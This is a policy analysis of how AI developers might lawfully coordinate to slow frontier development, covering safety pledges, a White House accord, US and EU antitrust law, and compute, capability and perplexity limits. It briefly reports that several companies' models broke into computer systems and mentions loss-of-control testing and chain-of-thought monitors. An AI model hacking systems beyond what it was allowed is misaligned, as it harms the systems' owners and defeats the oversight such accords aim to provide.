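In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the promise to pause whenever safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic promised instead to publish regular risk reports and plans for improving its safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, argued in TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*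 (2026) that stopping alone would help nobody if competitors kept going.

Armstrong's model partly supports this argument, because one team's commitment to safety barely changes a race among five. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and its pledge was valuable because it applied even in a close race. A promise to pause only with a significant lead covers situations in which a developer gives up the least by pausing. Such situations may be rare, since Amodei thinks the race between US developers is close. Anthropic also decides for itself whether its lead is significant.

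Chris Painter of METR raised a different objection in the TIME article. A fixed threshold forces a company to stop and decide at a particular moment. He feared that without one, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

Anthropic has since done more than the new wording requires. Amodei says it held back Mythos for months and later delayed pretraining its next model. The first delay fits the new policy, because Amodei thought Mythos was several months ahead. But discretionary delays do less to support an agreement, because a rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and the new policy makes that much harder to predict. In November, Amodei wrote that the company "would stop" if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he did not say what evidence would convince him.

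### OpenAI's adjustment clause

In April 2025, OpenAI added its own exception to the *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. If another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may loosen its own requirements. It must first confirm that the danger has really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and conclude that the adjustment will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

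The case for the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve little when criminals can use another. If anyone can download a model that helps with cyberattacks, OpenAI's refusal of the same requests may mainly inconvenience security researchers. The clause might also discourage careless releases, since a rival that cuts safety to get ahead could lose its advantage when OpenAI responds. Players in repeated games often cooperate because of threats of this kind.

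But the threat works only if the rival cares about OpenAI's response, and the public suffers if OpenAI carries it out. Suppose three developers have similar clauses and rate their own safeguards at eight out of ten. A newcomer then releases a dangerous model with safeguards rated four. All three could drop to five and still be more careful than the newcomer. Each might judge that its own change added little risk, even if the three changes together added a lot. Criminals would also have four models to choose from, some probably better than the newcomer's.

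OpenAI judges whether it has met its own conditions. Outsiders can easily check only the public announcement, and they would probably learn of a secret adjustment from an employee or an accident. SB 53 helps because a company that must follow its published framework can't legally skip the announcement.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both included exceptions in their promises that depend on what competitors do. The exceptions are understandable, but they weaken the promises most when competition is intense. They also help explain why both companies now ask for rules that would bind everyone.

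### The White House accord, clause by clause

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to check itself and bring in an outside assessor. The accord does not give any company the right to inspect another, although Trump told reporters that the companies were "going to be policing each other", according to *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026).

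The signatories met members of the administration's AI task force on 3 December and agreed on the first deadlines, as reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

| Clause | What each company promised | Who checks | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | The company | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
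| Internal team | Give a team the power to make sure the controls work and fix any problems | The company | 31 December 2026 |
| Outside assessment | Work with an independent auditor or evaluator | An assessor working with the company | Hire an auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports and ensure that problems are fixed | The company's own directors | "Aim" to meet by 31 January 2027 |
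| Shared standards | Meet the other signatories regularly to agree on standards and best practices | Nobody | None |

The accord's most easily tested promise is in the clause on internal controls. The companies promised to "ensure" that their models do not hack other systems, and an outside victim could show that a company had failed to do so. This was a bold promise, since models from four of the six signatories had broken into systems that year. Most of the other wording is much looser, and a company could disagree with its critics indefinitely about whether its controls were "robust".

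The clause on outside assessment has attracted the most interest and the most criticism. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* compares it to financial regulation, where managers are not the only judges of whether their controls work. But the accord does not name the auditors or set detailed standards for what they must test. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it also does not explain who is qualified or what makes an assessor independent. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, or ask for a report on a few safe topics and leave out the biggest risks. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different assessments. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gap she describes is clear from the accord's text.

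Desai would require assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose any business ties to the company and submit their work to independent review. Their reports would list what they had left out. These demands are modest by the standards of financial auditing, and state law could soon impose some of them. California passed laws in October that create a process for validating AI auditors, and Illinois requires safety audits, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

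Amodei says the accord advocates steps similar to embedding evaluators. This overstates the clause, which a company could satisfy by hiring an auditor who visited once a year and saw only selected documents.

The board committees could be useful if their members are willing to challenge management. Directors can demand documents that no outsider would see, and they can dismiss a chief executive. But even directors who are independent of management have a duty to the company, which may lose customers if it delays a model.

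In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories mention legislation only as something that might make sense later, as AI develops. Congress is already considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require internal risk management and independent evaluation. The accord could help that bill because six companies have publicly accepted its basic ideas. Opponents could equally argue that the companies are doing this work without a law.

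Trump called the accord "morally binding". It has no legal penalties, and no federal agency supervises compliance. US consumer-protection law might still apply, because it forbids companies to deceive their customers and a false safety claim could count as deception. Andrew Ferguson, whose Federal Trade Commission enforces that law, is one of the four officials leading the "Super Intelligence Force" that Trump announced on 4 October. The force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report is due at about the same time as the accord's last deadlines.

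The deadlines improve on the 2023 commitments, which had no follow-up of this kind. However, the White House and the companies took more than nine weeks to agree on them, and as of early December no deadline had passed. The first test will come at the end of December, when anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. Meeting every deadline would still prove only that the teams, auditors and committees existed. Showing that they could make a difference would require a published audit, preferably an unfavourable one.

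The accord also leaves out important developers. Microsoft and Amazon signed the 2023 commitments but are not among the accord's six signatories, and neither is any Chinese company. Their absence matters less than it would in an agreement to slow down, because an internal audit burdens a company far less than losing its lead would. The accord does not limit how fast a company may improve its models or require it to stop if an auditor finds a serious problem.

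### After the September endorsements

The leaders of four rival companies endorsed slower development on 12 September, but they promised very different things. The next day, Berkowitz wondered whether they agreed on what "slow" meant.

| Leader | Position on 12 September | What followed by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Proposed pacing and committed to embedded evaluators | Evaluators began work; the company delayed pretraining by at least six weeks |
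| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Agreed, and promised to match the commitment on evaluators | The company paused training for 11 days and began writing safety cases; it brought GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT in November |
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI | "Dario is right" | The company signed the accord and began a limited trial of Grok 4.8 |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Called the direction correct but said the details needed work | Google signed the accord and released three Gemini 4 models in November; Hassabis endorsed Britain's G20 proposal |

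The two leaders who made a specific promise have done more than the two who only endorsed a general direction. With only four companies, this could easily be a coincidence. Anthropic and OpenAI had both admitted to serious incidents and had other reasons to act. OpenAI's September pause followed a security failure, so it might have happened without any endorsement. The access given to evaluators is better evidence that the promises mattered, although neither company appears to have given them all the access it promised.

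Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. This statement is more useful than an endorsement of pacing, since anyone can check whether the company goes public. OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons for waiting that he did not mention.

None of the four named a speed, a date or a model that their company would give up if the others did the same. Amodei came closest when he asked for limits on the rate of progress, but he wanted governments to help set them. ABC News reported that competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and Trump's opposition stood in the way of a joint effort. By late October there was also a legal obstacle. According to Crowell & Moring, plaintiffs had filed antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development, and the accord's regular meetings on standards could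 raise similar concerns.

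## Competition law and agreements to slow down

Anthropic waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. This is legal because the company decided to do it alone. If it agreed with OpenAI that both companies would wait, the agreement could violate US competition law (known as antitrust law). If Congress required the wait, both companies would be obeying the law.

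### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains trade a little, so the Supreme Court reads the Act as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts decide what is unreasonable in two ways.

Some agreements are illegal per se, which means a plaintiff has to prove only that the agreement existed, and the court will not consider the reasons for it. Price-fixing is the best-known example. Another is a "naked" limit on output, an agreement between competitors whose only purpose is to produce less. Such limits leave customers paying more or going without.

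Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The companies can then show that it also helps competition, for example by making a new product possible. If they succeed, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

A pact to slow AI development could be illegal per se, according to *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). Nicholas Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that rivals who agreed to pause would be promising one another not to build or launch new models. If a court treated that promise as a limit on output, the companies could not justify it by citing the danger they wanted to avoid.

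A court might not treat an agreement to slow down as automatically illegal. Developers that slowed down together could still sell as many subscriptions as before, and customers would only have to wait longer for better models. US authorities have objected to this kind of conduct, however. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. The carmakers settled, so no court decided whether the alleged agreement was automatically illegal. Judges also prefer to treat only familiar kinds of agreement as automatically illegal, and a pact to slow AI for safety would be new to them. Developers therefore have a reasonable argument for the rule of reason, but they might still lose under it.

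### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a code of ethics that stopped engineers from discussing fees until a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that competing on price would tempt engineers to do cheap and dangerous work. The Court rejected this defence without deciding whether it was true, calling it "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act", because Congress had already decided that competition serves the public. The Court added that badly made cars, drugs and aircraft parts can also kill people, so an exception for dangerous products would leave little of the Act in force.

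To justify slowing down together, AI developers would make much the same argument as the engineers, that competition pushes each of them to neglect safety. Even under the rule of reason, a court that followed the 1978 decision would count only benefits to competition. Developers could argue that customers would get more reliable models, or that more businesses would buy AI if they trusted it. Plaintiffs would reply that each developer can make its own models more reliable, and that the market rewards those that do.

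Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who were not customers. The second point is not very strong, since a collapsing bridge can also kill people who never hired an engineer. AI differs mainly in the scale of the possible harm, and judges would have to decide whether that was enough to depart from the 1978 decision.

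Most companies would rather not test in court whether an agreement to slow down is legal. A plaintiff who wins an antitrust case collects three times the harm. Suppose 50 million subscribers pay $20 a month and a slowdown makes their subscriptions worth 5% less for a year. The harm is $12 each, or $600 million in total, and the damages are $1.8 billion. Any one defendant could have to pay all of it. The largest developers could afford this, but they would also face years of litigation, and Felstead expects the prospect of litigation alone to discourage cooperation that might turn out to be legal.

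### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Companies that work together on safety have four main kinds of legal protection:

- **The 2014 cybersecurity statement.** The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to break antitrust law.
- **The National Cooperative Research and Production Act.** Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the two agencies of a joint project pay only the actual harm if they lose, not three times as much. Bodies that set standards get similar protection, but the companies that take part in them do not.
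- **Agency review letters.** A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether it currently intends to sue. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions.
- **The right to petition.** Since a 1961 decision about railroads, the Supreme Court has let competitors lobby the government together, even for laws that would hurt their rivals.

These protections are most useful where the legal risk is already low:

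| Cooperation | Legal risk | 2014 statement | Research act | Review letter | Petitioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing vulnerability data | Low | Covers technical details and defences | Covers joint research on fixes | Could well be favourable | Covers asking for a reporting law |
| Setting common test standards | Low to moderate | Covers little beyond security threats | Covers joint research and the standards body | Could be favourable if outsiders can take part | Covers asking for mandatory tests |
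| Exchanging release dates | High | Does not cover strategic plans | Covers only what a joint project reasonably needs | Doubtful | Does not cover a private exchange |
| Agreeing a training limit | Highest | Does not cover it | Excludes most limits on members' other research | Very doubtful | Covers asking for a legal limit only |

When OpenAI found a flaw in the compression tool Brotli, telling its rivals would have made them safer without affecting anyone's plans for new models. Agreeing on common tests carries more legal risk than sharing such warnings, because large companies can design the tests to keep competitors out. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with their supporters to vote down a rival plastic product. The steel makers argued that this counted as petitioning government, since many local authorities adopted the association's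 code. The Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1988.

Exchanging release dates can slow a race even if no developer promises to wait. A developer that knows its rivals will launch nothing before March can delay its own model until then without losing customers. This effect also makes the exchange legally dangerous, since a court could infer from it that the companies had agreed to wait.

An agreed training limit is the most direct way to slow development, but it has the least protection under competition law. The law firm Holland & Knight advises that a court would be more sympathetic to rivals that invested jointly in safety research while each set its own timetable. Companies also cannot rely on the right to petition if they stop work to pressure the government. Lawyers in Washington, DC, jointly refused to represent poor defendants until the city raised their fees. In 1990, the Supreme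 Court held that their boycott was automatically illegal, even though its purpose was to change government policy. Developers that jointly stopped training until Congress passed a safety law would be in a similar position.

Felstead compares several versions of a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until the first has dealt with the danger. If each developer decides for itself whether to pause, the legal risk is small. A formal agreement to pause could be automatically illegal. An intermediate version, in which each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, is easier to defend. But one developer's failed test would still stop another's work, so a court could see the contracts as a single agreement.

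The terms that make a slowdown agreement credible also make it easier to challenge in court. Rivals want written commitments, notice of failed tests, inspections and penalties for cheating, all of which would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. In the evolutionary models described earlier, voluntary agreements worked because signatories punished those who broke them, but a court would probably refuse to enforce the penalties in an illegal agreement. Under current US law, AI developers may be unable to sign such an agreement safely or rely on a court to uphold it.

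### The dispute over a waiver

When Amodei called for slower development in September, he described some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and said they would need government support. He wrote that the government would not have to join the companies' discussions but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*.

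It is unclear whether the waiver would only let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of development or also let them adopt such limits, which would be a much larger request. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes it as permission to discuss them. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by early October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a "broad" exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown.

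The response in Washington was mostly hostile. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, as quoted by the legal site Mondaq. He meant that established companies could use both to keep out newcomers. PYMNTS reported that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies shared his concern. Critics on the left and right made similar accusations. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, published in The American Conservative, argued that slowing the frontier would chiefly benefit companies like Anthropic.

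The Justice Department was more welcoming, though it did not offer an exemption. Stanley Woodward, who heads its antitrust division, said existing law allowed some cooperation on safety. He pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement and promised that anyone at a frontier developer who wanted to discuss a concern "would get a meeting". The department was also considering new guidance.

Two antitrust officials from the Biden administration agreed that developers needed no exemption. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC, said existing laws could already deal with dangerous or defective products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, said companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

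The officials are right about much of what developers might want to do together, such as sharing information about threats or testing models, but they have not shown that developers could lawfully agree to slow down. Mondaq notes that the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle questions about pace, capabilities or release dates. Kanter's point also applies better to fixing security flaws than to delaying a model for months. A company can do either alone, but a long delay may let a less careful rival take the lead.

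Antitrust experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, took a similar view to the officials. In the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be enough. One warned that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that restrict competition. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, and thought the *Professional Engineers* decision might forbid it. The Chamber did not name the experts, so readers cannot check whether any work for AI companies or their rivals.

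### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other paying subscribers across the country. The plaintiffs claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is very close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

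The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own. They object to what they call a "shortcut", in which companies "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability" (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). They do not object to companies asking Congress, the White House or an agency for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026). The case therefore depends on whether the companies made a private agreement.

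The evidence for an agreement to slow down is weak. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely heavily on public statements, including Amodei's request for a waiver and Altman's reply that OpenAI need not wait for one. These could suggest that the companies knew they needed permission and went ahead without it, but Altman's full statement, in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, is about starting work to give the public confidence in AI safety. He did not accept a joint speed limit. Amodei's request also suggests that he had not yet made the agreement he wanted the waiver for.

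Since 2007, the Supreme Court has required antitrust plaintiffs to allege facts that suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. Four executives can support the same idea and still make separate decisions. A court can sometimes infer an agreement from public statements, especially if each company offers to act on condition that the others do. However, the September endorsements contained no specific limits on pace.

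The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which employees of frontier developers described the pressure not to slow down unilaterally. The statement adds little to their case because the signatories were asking the US government to support an international effort, and the right to petition covers such requests.

The plaintiffs would also struggle to prove that subscribers lost anything. All four companies launched or began testing new models after the alleged agreement, and Anthropic cut the price of its top model. The plaintiffs could reply that better models would have come sooner without the agreement. They might point to OpenAI's pause in September and Anthropic's delay in November, but the companies can explain both as separate responses to their own security problems.

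So far, the reported rulings have concerned procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate its part of the case and invoked arbitration, a private alternative to court. The plaintiffs opposed both moves on 27 October, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the claims. That decision does not show whether the judge thinks the companies made an agreement.

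The same four companies also face a lawsuit for not slowing down enough. On 12 November, non-profits sued them and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI that could escape human control (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). A company could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by stopping on its own, but that is also the choice most likely to make it lose its lead.

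### Ways to make coordination legal

Congress could pass an antitrust exemption that protected developers from private plaintiffs and state governments as well as federal agencies. It could limit the exemption to particular agreements, require a regulator to approve each one, and set an expiry date. But an exemption would permit a slowdown without requiring one, so any developer could refuse to join. The developers that did join would also write the first draft of their own rules.

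Agency guidance would be quicker because it needs no new law. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and have since opened a public inquiry into replacing them. New guidelines could explain how developers may share information about vulnerabilities or test models together, and when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason. Courts may find guidance persuasive, but it would not stop subscribers or state attorneys general from suing. The agencies cannot grant a full waiver, because only Congress can change the Sherman Act.

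The government could reduce the need for private negotiation by meeting each developer separately and setting the terms itself, so that rivals did not have to exchange their plans. The Defense Production Act already allows something similar. It gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow voluntary agreements that the government sponsors for national defence. The government used the Act in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment, but using it to hold back a product would go well beyond that.

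Demis Hassabis has proposed an industry body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers under the supervision of a federal agency. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), who would prefer a new government agency, report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman and Musk praised Hassabis's proposal. The legal comparison depends on federal supervision. In 1975, the Supreme Court let stock exchanges fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given a regulator power over those commissions. Without a similar law, an AI body would be a group of competitors setting rules for one another, with no such protection from antitrust law.

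Felstead considers a legal mandate the cleanest solution. Companies that all obey the same law are not conspiring with each other. Amodei's November proposal for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would work this way. Unlike an exemption, it would also bind US developers that did not want to slow down. The main disadvantage is that Congress could impose a bad rule on everyone.

The government has already restrained a developer without an agreement between rivals. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who consider this kind of presidential regulation less transparent, accountable and stable than legislation. Such regulation would be a poor basis for a slowdown meant to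 last a year or two.

Different kinds of cooperation may need different solutions. Guidance should be enough for developers to share vulnerabilities and set tests, but an agreement to limit the pace of development needs a law to be reasonably safe from private lawsuits.

### How European law differs

Anthropic has said that an effective pause would need developers in several countries, so an agreement could also come under European Union law. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty mentions agreements that limit "technical development", which makes it easier to apply to a slowdown than the Sherman Act's general wording. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

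EU law allows an agreement that restricts competition if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999, the Commission approved a deal in which washing-machine makers stopped selling their least efficient machines, partly because the whole of society would benefit from less pollution. AI developers defending a slowdown could therefore make more of its safety benefits under EU law than in a US court. But a pact among nearly all frontier developers might leave too little competition. The companies would have to judge this themselves, and could be fined up to 10% of their worldwide revenue if they were wrong.

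## What an agreed slowdown would limit

In September, the New York State Assembly (2026) published a call for frontier developers to negotiate and set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that outsiders could verify. Developers would first have to decide what to limit. They could restrict the computing power used to train a model, its abilities, its use in building later models, or its release to customers. Developers would still have some way to advance under each of these limits.

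| Limit on | Measure | What it misses | How a developer could keep advancing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic operations performed during training | Better methods, and computing power spent on running the finished model | Train more efficiently, or let models work longer on each problem |
| Measured capability | Scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or a general score such as perplexity | Abilities that nobody tests for | Stay just below the threshold, then improve the model with tools and further training |
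| Use of new models in AI research | Days between the end of training and the first such use | Research by older models and by early versions of the new one | Do other necessary work during the wait |
| Release | Date on which customers get access | Everything the developer does internally | Use the unreleased model to build the next one |

### Amodei's steps and principles

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps, not necessarily in strict order. In the first, every frontier developer would accept embedded evaluators. In the second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law required it. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, quotes him as saying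 of the second step that companies should start setting standards voluntarily because laws take time to pass.

His November essay turned these ideas into five principles for US legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), an opinion piece hostile to him, outlines them as follows:

1. Developers assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents to the public. They may show sensitive material only to evaluators or regulators.
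2. Government agencies or licensed private testers check each model for dangers in biology, hacking and loss of control. They also test how well the developer protects its weights and research secrets. The government can block training, internal use or release if the risk is unacceptable.
3. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, who come from the government or from licensed private organisations.
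4. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer waits "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" before using it to improve later models. An agency can make the wait much longer.
5. An agency sets capability thresholds and the safeguards that each one requires. It blocks any model that crosses a threshold without them, even if the model poses no imminent danger.

The first and third principles mainly give officials information. The other three could delay a model, and only the waiting period specifies a number. Information alone may have little effect if companies treat reporting it as paperwork. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and kept a separate policy for its own use.

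Amodei says he will make passing these principles one of his top priorities. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, agrees with many of them but doubts that Anthropic will support them in practice. According to Common Dreams, he says the only federal AI safety bill the company's lobbyists have promoted was an industry draft in October, which would have let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic danger. Amodei's fifth principle rejects that restriction. To test Anthropic's support, Bullock suggests that someone write the bill Amodei describes and see whether the company backs it.

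### Training compute

Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, or floating-point operations. For a standard language model, the total is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens therefore needs

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

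A developer can calculate this number before it starts training, rather than having to test a finished model, so an agency could stop a forbidden training run before it produced a model.

A compute threshold can also determine which companies a law covers without capping compute. A framework that Anthropic published in June 2026 would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook for the AI age*. SB 53 uses a higher threshold, 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic wanted regulators to review the framework's thresholds at least once a year and eventually replace them with measures of capability, because it expected dangerous models to need less compute over time.

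The same trend would weaken a cap. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today would take 10²⁴ in about three years and four months. A cap on training compute also wouldn't limit the compute used later, when the finished model works through a difficult problem or thousands of copies run in parallel.

The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, addressed some of these gaps in a draft treaty in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that agreed to these limits:

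- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates GPT-4 required.
- Nobody may spend more than 10²³ FLOP on further training of an existing model. Without this rule, developers could keep improving the powerful models they already have.
- Governments must report training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance.
- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored facility. At realistic speeds, 16 of these chips would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

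The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the limits harder to verify. Without this ban, better methods would gradually make a fixed cap ineffective. But the ban is probably the treaty's most intrusive provision, because a method that makes training more efficient can be a few pages of mathematics, and many people who study such methods have no interest in superintelligence.

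People could continue to use existing AI. The halt would last until development could proceed without the dangers the treaty is meant to prevent, which the MIRI team thinks could take decades. Deciding when to end it would require judgment, and the countries that gained most from the halt might judge differently from the rest. A country could withdraw with a year's notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. Arms-control treaties contain similar clauses, but a year is a long time in AI development, and other countries might start preparing to race as soon as one gave notice.

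### Capability thresholds

Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. Thresholds target dangerous capabilities directly, so an efficient small model would face the same rules as an inefficient large one with the same abilities. A developer with good safeguards could also continue development, which gives developers a reason to invest in safeguards.

But somebody has to measure the capabilities reliably. Suppose the threshold is 50 correct answers out of 100, and a developer's model has a true success rate of 55%. If the questions are independent, the model will score below 50 by chance about 13% of the time. A developer that trained five similar versions and submitted the one with the lowest score would fall below the threshold about half the time. The developer could also make little effort to bring out the model's abilities during the test and then give customers better tools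 afterwards.

A more basic problem is that testers can only check for dangers they have thought of. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield are researchers at the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. They argue that regulating models one at a time will fail because nobody can reliably tell what a model might later do. They fear that companies would "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", Common Dreams reports. This objection is stronger the more an agency relies on tests. An agency could require an argument that a model is safe, like the safety cases OpenAI now writes, but it would still have to judge whether the argument was sound.

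Thresholds would also take time to prepare. The AI Futures Project claims that the US government could already require companies to pace development, with very little setup. The claim is more plausible for a waiting period or a compute cap, which needs only a number and a way to check it, than for a set of thresholds for biology, hacking and loss of control.

### OpenAI's evolving limits

OpenAI's November proposal has two principles. One would require a developer to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each capability threshold, much as Amodei suggests. The other would limit how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people could not understand it. This limit goes further than Amodei's fifth principle, which would not cap the capability of a sufficiently safe model.

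The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and as people's own abilities grew. Altman wrote, in a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*, that the near-term constraint would be whether people can monitor and align the models. He admitted that this was "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that OpenAI does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

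### Perplexity as a shared measure

OpenAI would base its thresholds partly on perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed as an industry standard on 22 November. During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text outside its training data, and lower scores are better. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives the logarithm of the score for several models and the abilities that appeared at each level. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, readers can convert these figures into the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token.

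| Model | Log-perplexity | Probability of correct token | New abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% | Unknown |

Pachocki argues that entirely new abilities emerged across these seemingly small differences, and that nobody could have predicted which would appear at which score. He worries most that AI will soon find better methods of pretraining. He thinks AI could make many discoveries in this field in quick succession as early as 2027, as it recently has in mathematics, and that safety research probably would not keep up.

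OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed a limit that developers would promise not to cross until they reach a specific safety milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. He did not name an initial limit or a date, according to do Rosario (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*.

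One clear advantage of perplexity over compute is that the score improves when a developer finds a more efficient method, even if the developer uses no more chips. Developers can also track perplexity during training, before anyone knows what the finished model can do. But Pachocki himself gives four reasons for caution.

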